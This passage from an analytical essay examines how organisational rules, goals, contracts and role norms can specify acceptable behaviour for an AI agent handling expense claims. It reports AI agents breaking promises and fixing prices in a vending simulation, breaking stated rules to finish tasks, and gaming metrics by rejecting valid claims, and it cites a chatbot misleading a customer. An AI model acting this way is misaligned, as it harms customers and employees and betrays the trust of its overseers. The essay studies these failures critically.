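These experiments compared different pairs of designs, mostly on different tasks:

| Study | Designs compared | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | Whole procedure in the prompt, or one task at a time | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 |
| Kang and colleagues (PolicyGuard) | Policy in the prompt, checks in code, self-review, or an outside checker | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
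| Kang and colleagues (PolicyGuide) | Text or a graph in the prompt, or a checker with or without the graph | GPT-5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conversation, checklist, instruction, or gate | Qwen3.6-35B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| *Organizational Memory* | No rules, retrieved passages, or retrieved rules | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

None of these studies compared the same policy as prose, as a BPMN model and as enforced constraints. PolicyGuide comes closest, but its graph isn't BPMN and its enforcement is advisory. ContrAgent's test compared a prompt with enforced contracts and had no process model. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* observes that research on BPMN and language models has mostly concerned drawing diagrams rather than executing them, which may partly explain the gap. Kaltenpoth, Skolik and colleagues generated rules from BPMN models and retrieved them for agents, which made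 the agents more reliable, according to the organisational memory paper. This is evidence that the rules helped, but it doesn't show whether the diagram was a better source for them than the text.

A fair experiment would start with a policy whose owner had already settled the disputed cases, so that a translator's interpretation would not favour any version. One group of agents would get the policy as text, and a second would get it as a BPMN diagram. For a third group, a workflow engine would run the diagram and call the agent for individual tasks. A fourth would get the text while software enforced the constraints. Someone who had not written the constraints should decide which traces comply, because the fourth group would have an advantage if the test used the same formulas as the enforcement software.

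The tasks should include valid requests that an overcautious agent would refuse, and requests that the policy's writers did not foresee, where fixed diagrams are most likely to fail. The researchers should also record how long each version takes to write, and how long it takes to change when the company raises its €500 limit.

The result could depend on which models were tested. None of the comparisons in the table include Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, the model that reached the right outcome most often in BABA-Bench. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that better reasoning reduces the benefit of enforcement, at least when the rules are clear. If a current model followed the plain text as reliably as the engine ran the diagram, a company would have little reason to draw the diagram just to improve compliance. It might still want an engine for payments, because an auditor can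 verify in advance that the engine never pays an unapproved claim.

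## Whether an organisation's rules define acceptable behaviour

Suppose the company has settled every disputed reading of its expense policy, and Agent 7 obeys all of it. Better checks can catch a false-pass because it breaks a written requirement, but the traveller who sends badly documented claims to the manager breaks no rule, and neither does an agent that works to rule. Whether obedience is enough depends on how much of what the company wants is in its rules and whether other people could accept what it wants. Economists, lawyers and management researchers studied both questions in human organisations long before anyone asked them about AI.

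### An organisation's goal as a set of constraints

One way to cover what the rules leave out is to give the agent the firm's goal and let it work out the rest. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, doubted that firms have a goal in this sense. *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) argues that a decision in an organisation must satisfy a set of requirements, and that the whole set is a better candidate for "the goal" than any one requirement.

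Simon used the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. Cost looks like the goal and nutrition like a constraint, but one could just as well fix the budget and look for the most nutritious diet. The expense process can also be written either way:

```
Version 1   minimise     the cost of handling claims
            subject to   at most 1% of payments go to false claims
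                         at least 95% of claims get a decision in ten days

Version 2   minimise     the share of payments that go to false claims
            subject to   handling costs at most €8 per claim
                         at least 95% of claims get a decision in ten days
```

If €8 is the lowest cost that version 1 allows, both versions can lead to the same process. A reader can't infer from the layout that "minimise cost" is the company's real aim.

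The layout matters more when the agent is good at optimising. Simon thought people mostly "satisfice", meaning they stop searching once they find a good enough option. A manager who has made the process cheap enough turns to something else. An agent told to minimise cost has no reason to stop, and it will sacrifice anything the formula omits, such as whether employees can reach a person when a claim goes wrong.

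In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business under instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It made more money than any earlier model. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and in a version with competitors it fixed prices with them. The model seems to have realised that the business was simulated, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat real customers, but it does show that a goal of maximising the bank balance does not itself rule out breaking promises or fixing prices.

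Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at Carnegie, added that the requirements conflict. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described a firm as a coalition whose members want different things and rarely settle their differences. Each department works on its own part of the problem, the firm accepts results that are good enough for everyone, and managers attend to conflicting goals one at a time. *Content and process*, a 2023 review of research in this tradition, concludes that latent conflict therefore persists throughout organisations.

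In the expense process, the finance department wants no false claims paid, and the sales department wants its travellers reimbursed without fuss. After a bad audit the handlers become stricter, and after enough complaints from sales they relax. Nobody decides how many honest employees the company is willing to annoy for each dishonest one it catches. A company that gives Agent 7 "the firm's goal" has to choose that number or let the agent choose it. If the agent chooses, it applies a fixed policy that neither department has seen, in place of a compromise they used to renegotiate every few months.

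Numerical targets don't remove the difficulty. *Structuring the situation*, a 2023 paper on goals in organisations, explains that firms turn goals into numbers so that accounting systems can track them, and adjust those targets by looking at their own past results and at their peers. An agent given this year's numbers therefore has only the current version of goals that the firm is still debating.

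Simon's view favours specifying an agent's work as limits within which it may choose, as Declare and normative frames do. Cyert and March's work suggests that the company cannot write a complete and consistent set of these limits. The agent therefore needs a way to refer conflicts back to the departments concerned, and someone there must have time to answer.

### Policies that forbid what targets reward

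Many organisations have written rules against behaviour they reward. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, an update of his 1975 article) describes a health claims division at a large American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The division measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but patients who were paid too much usually kept quiet, while those who were paid too little complained loudly. When a doctor's statement could refer to either of two operations, staff could write to ask which was meant, but this took time, and the company also tracked the share of claims paid within two days. New staff soon learned an informal norm: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

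The pay system didn't help. Outstanding workers got a 5% rise, ordinary ones 4%, and grossly negligent ones 3%, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise, and the firm got good attendance.

An expenses agent trained or selected on complaints and speed would probably learn the same habit. It might also learn to reject small, valid items, such as an €8 taxi fare, because it can do so and still have an excellent record if few employees bother to contest them. The agent could do both without breaking a rule about the order of steps.

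Kerr blames such failures partly on managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards, which he thinks can work in highly predictable areas but distort behaviour elsewhere. He also cites hypocrisy, because in some cases the people who set the rewards may have been getting the behaviour they wanted, whatever they claimed.

Sales targets at the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded conduct that the bank's ethics rules forbade. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. Some employees briefly moved a customer's money into a new account so that the sale would count towards their targets and bonuses. Over about five years the bank dismissed roughly 5,300 people for improper sales practices, but it abolished the targets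 only after the regulators had announced their findings.

A 2017 report commissioned by Wells Fargo's independent directors found that the managers responsible had treated the problem as wrongdoing by individuals and resisted changing the sales model. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charged several former executives in 2020, it blamed the business model itself, which it said imposed intentionally unreasonable sales goals. That year, the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

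Norms inferred from the bank's policy manual would have looked respectable but revealed almost nothing about what branches rewarded. Norms inferred from its event logs would have had the opposite problem. A rule that a sale counts only once the account is funded would have passed every account that an employee funded with the customer's own money, because it didn't test whether the customer had agreed.

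A company can recreate this arrangement in software by putting its ethics policy in an agent's instructions and its sales target in the training reward. When the two conflict, the reward has shaped the agent's behaviour far more than a policy it reads at the start of each task. Before deployment, the company should at least check how an agent could meet each target while breaking the policy, and whether any record would show the violation.

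Correcting the target is only part of the remedy. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the accounting research after Kerr for reducing rewards to incentive pay and treating measurement and pay as enough to produce the desired behaviour. Kerr acknowledged that some employees do good work despite the reward system, though he thought their employer deserved no credit for it.

### Terms that nobody wrote down

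Employment contracts also leave out a great deal, yet most employees behave acceptably. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use this fact to analyse how people specify what they want from AI. They treat the reward function, which assigns a value to each thing an AI agent might do in each situation, as a contract. Economists and lawyers have long known that people can't in practice write a "complete contingent contract" covering every action in every state of the world, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

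Even a simple contract has gaps. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, though neither side means it to apply in those cases. The drafters may not have thought of these events, or may have found it too expensive to cover them all. They leave out other matters, such as the purpose of Lena's trip, because no court could verify them. Some gaps are deliberate, since parties who will know more later may do better to settle a question then or leave it to a judge. For the same reason, a company has good reason not to decide in advance how Agent 7 should treat every kind of receipt.

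Contracts work despite their gaps because law and social norms fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI accidents, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes walks around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, so her contract has an implied term against breaking it. The Court of Appeal relied on this kind of implied term when it ruled against the railway workers who had worked to rule.

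Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes and there is a vase in its path. Adding "don't break things" to its reward would not be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, and then breaking the vase would be acceptable unless those people consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing down a community's norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want AI that can predict which actions the community would condemn and that treats this condemnation as a penalty.

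Language models have since made the first half of that proposal much easier. A current model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases, shame and liability, and would very probably avoid the vase without being told. The second half is less certain, because an agent can write down a rule and still break it to finish a task, as many did in Unfinished-Bench.

Sanctions are also harder to transfer. An employee who cheats risks her job and reputation, but Agent 7 has neither in any sense known to affect it. Courts can still hold the company responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such rulings give companies a reason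 to be careful, but they come after the damage, and an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone sues.

The economics of contracts offers two more suggestions. The first concerns jobs in which only some of the work is easy to measure. Paying teachers by test scores can make them neglect what the tests leave out, so a fixed salary may be better even when scores are available. It is easy to measure how fast Agent 7 makes a decision but hard to measure how carefully it checks receipts, so a company that wants care should reward speed less than it could, and perhaps not at all.

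The other suggestion is to "sell the firm to the agent". When a contract can't cover everything, it sometimes works best to give the agent the overall returns, so that it bears the consequences of its decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose rewarding an AI that tags photographs on a social network for measures such as the network's size, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for accuracy. This would catch some offensive mistakes that a narrow accuracy score misses. But firm-wide results reflect harm to outsiders only when it also harms the firm. For years, Wells Fargo presented its sales figures to investors as a sign of success, so an agent rewarded for the bank's overall results would also have gained from the fake accounts until the scandal broke.

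### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different source for the missing terms, the standards appropriate to an AI system's social role. It argues that the system should meet these standards rather than satisfy the preferences of its user or of humanity as a whole, as is commonly assumed. People's preferences change, depend on other people, and often follow from values that matter more to them than what they want at the moment. By these standards, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and refuses to harm others on request.

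Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training already works roughly like this, although its developers describe it differently. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like it. Lena may want her private weekend to count as a business trip. An agent that meets the standards of a good assistant would help her claim what the company owes her but decline to relabel the weekend.

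Organisations have modelled roles for decades, so an enterprise model might seem to contain the required standards already. It supplies some of them:

| Norm for a good expenses handler | What an enterprise model can supply |
|---|---|
| Approve only claims within your authority | The full rule, in an ontology of roles |
| Decide each claim within ten days | The full rule, as an obligation with a deadline |
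| Read the receipts carefully | The name of the task, but no standard of care |
| Tell employees when they have claimed less than they are owed | Usually nothing, unless someone thought to add it |
| Refuse to help a manager hide a payment from the tax office | Usually nothing, and the lines of authority may favour the manager |

The first two norms concern powers and deadlines, which these models were built to describe. The others come from training, professional codes, law and ordinary decency. A company that hires an accountant doesn't have to spell out many of these, because her profession taught them to her and can expel her for ignoring them. A role in TOVE has goals and the authority to pursue them, but no profession to teach or enforce the other norms.

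A role can also be badly designed. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) compares administration to acting, in which the task is to know one's part and play it. The result therefore depends on the part as well as the actor. Managers at Wells Fargo set sales targets that some employees met by opening accounts without customers' permission, so an employee could fulfil the role as managers had defined it and still harm customers.

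Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore add that everyone with a stake in an AI system should help negotiate its standards, including people outside the organisation that runs it. They give the example of a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy this, but copyright holders could reasonably have a veto. Those with a stake in Agent 7 include the finance department, the tax authority and the employees whose claims it judges. Some institutions for this already exist. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which has a say over software that can monitor their behaviour or performance. This would include most systems that check expense claims.

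People may not agree, however, or may not have time to negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI system could follow the norms people would accept if they did negotiate, and that agreeing on a few standards is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this reply, arguing that because it takes effort to work out what everyone would agree to, an agent should use simpler approximations, such as established rules, when little is at stake, and reason more fully about the parties' interests in unusual or serious cases. A good handler of expense claims likewise applies the usual rule to a bus ticket but thinks harder about a €9,000 hotel bill. But an agent that imagines an agreement can imagine one that suits its task, without the consent of anyone affected, so the company would do better to ask people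 about decisions that cost them money.

### What a safety guarantee would require

Some AI researchers want safety guarantees that don't depend on an agent's good judgement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components that such a guarantee would need. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is accurate.

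An enterprise model has parts that correspond to all three, and they differ greatly in quality:

| Component | Closest part of an enterprise model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Process model, with the company's assumptions about trips and receipts | It covers recorded events and a fixed list of actions |
| Safety specification | Business rules, constraints and norms | The company writes it, mostly for its own purposes |
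| Verifier | Model checker or solver | Its proofs hold only for the model it is given |

The verifier is the best of the three. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a formal proof at level 9, or 10 if people can read and check it. A model checker that proves the company never pays an unapproved claim is near the top of this scale.

Their specification scale, from 0 to 7, is useful for comparing the five views. A written expense policy belongs at level 2, which covers prose that an opaque AI system interprets. Level 3 covers hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties. At level 4, the overall rule is in logic, but learned components decide whether concepts apply. The expense process comes close to level 4 when a decision table settles the outcome and a language model decides whether the receipts are complete.

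Process models provide a much weaker world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check a system's outputs, while people usually care about outcomes. In the expense process, the output is a payment, and the desired outcome is that the company has paid for a real business trip. Zave and Jackson's domain knowledge is meant to fill this gap, but process models mostly leave it out.

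Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of including too much. An enterprise model includes too little, because its closed list of actions leaves out whatever else the agent could do with email or a file editor. The company can extend the list to everything the agent's accounts permit, but many proofs will then fail.

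Human behaviour is hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can specify a set of things a person might do and require the proof to hold for all of them. In the expense process, if the model lets employees mark trips truthfully or falsely, a checker can still prove that nobody gets paid without an approval. It can't prove that the company pays only for real trips, and the failed proof shows that the process depends on employees being honest.

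The world model may also be wrong. If the chance of a relevant error is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety in the real world with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without an error. A proof that the error rate per step is low can therefore give only a weak guarantee for a long task.

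Critics of this programme object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them visible. That is a good answer for narrow systems. The early uses they suggest include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A payment system that can't pay an unconfirmed bank account would be a similar project. But an agent that negotiates with suppliers would need a model of what suppliers believe and want, which no enterprise model contains.

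One response is to have agents learn the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act. They would also build a symbolic version of it that software can verify and use to detect departures from the specification. The paper cites earlier results on learning world models with measurable error, but the full system is still a plan. Learning would help with things the agent can observe, such as how often a hotel sends a corrected bill, but an agent that learns only from expense records would still know nothing about the trips.

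Better modelling would not settle whose interests belong in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues think it should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. A company's rules express the criteria of whoever had the authority to write them. Outsiders appear in its models mainly as sources of events. In BPMN, for instance, a modeller can draw a customer as an empty box that exchanges messages with the company, without showing how a late or mistaken message affects the customer.

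Suppose the company uses a second agent to collect unpaid invoices, and its rules require a reminder every three days until the customer pays. The agent sends a thirtieth reminder to a small business whose owner is in hospital. The process is sound, the agent has the authority to send reminders, and the trace conforms. The company can add an exception for illness once someone complains, but the owner had no part in writing the rule and may not know whom to ask. Consumer law limits some such conduct, and a careful company would add those limits to the agent's specification. For conduct the law does not limit, the company needs to give people outside it a way to reach someone who has the power to stop the agent.
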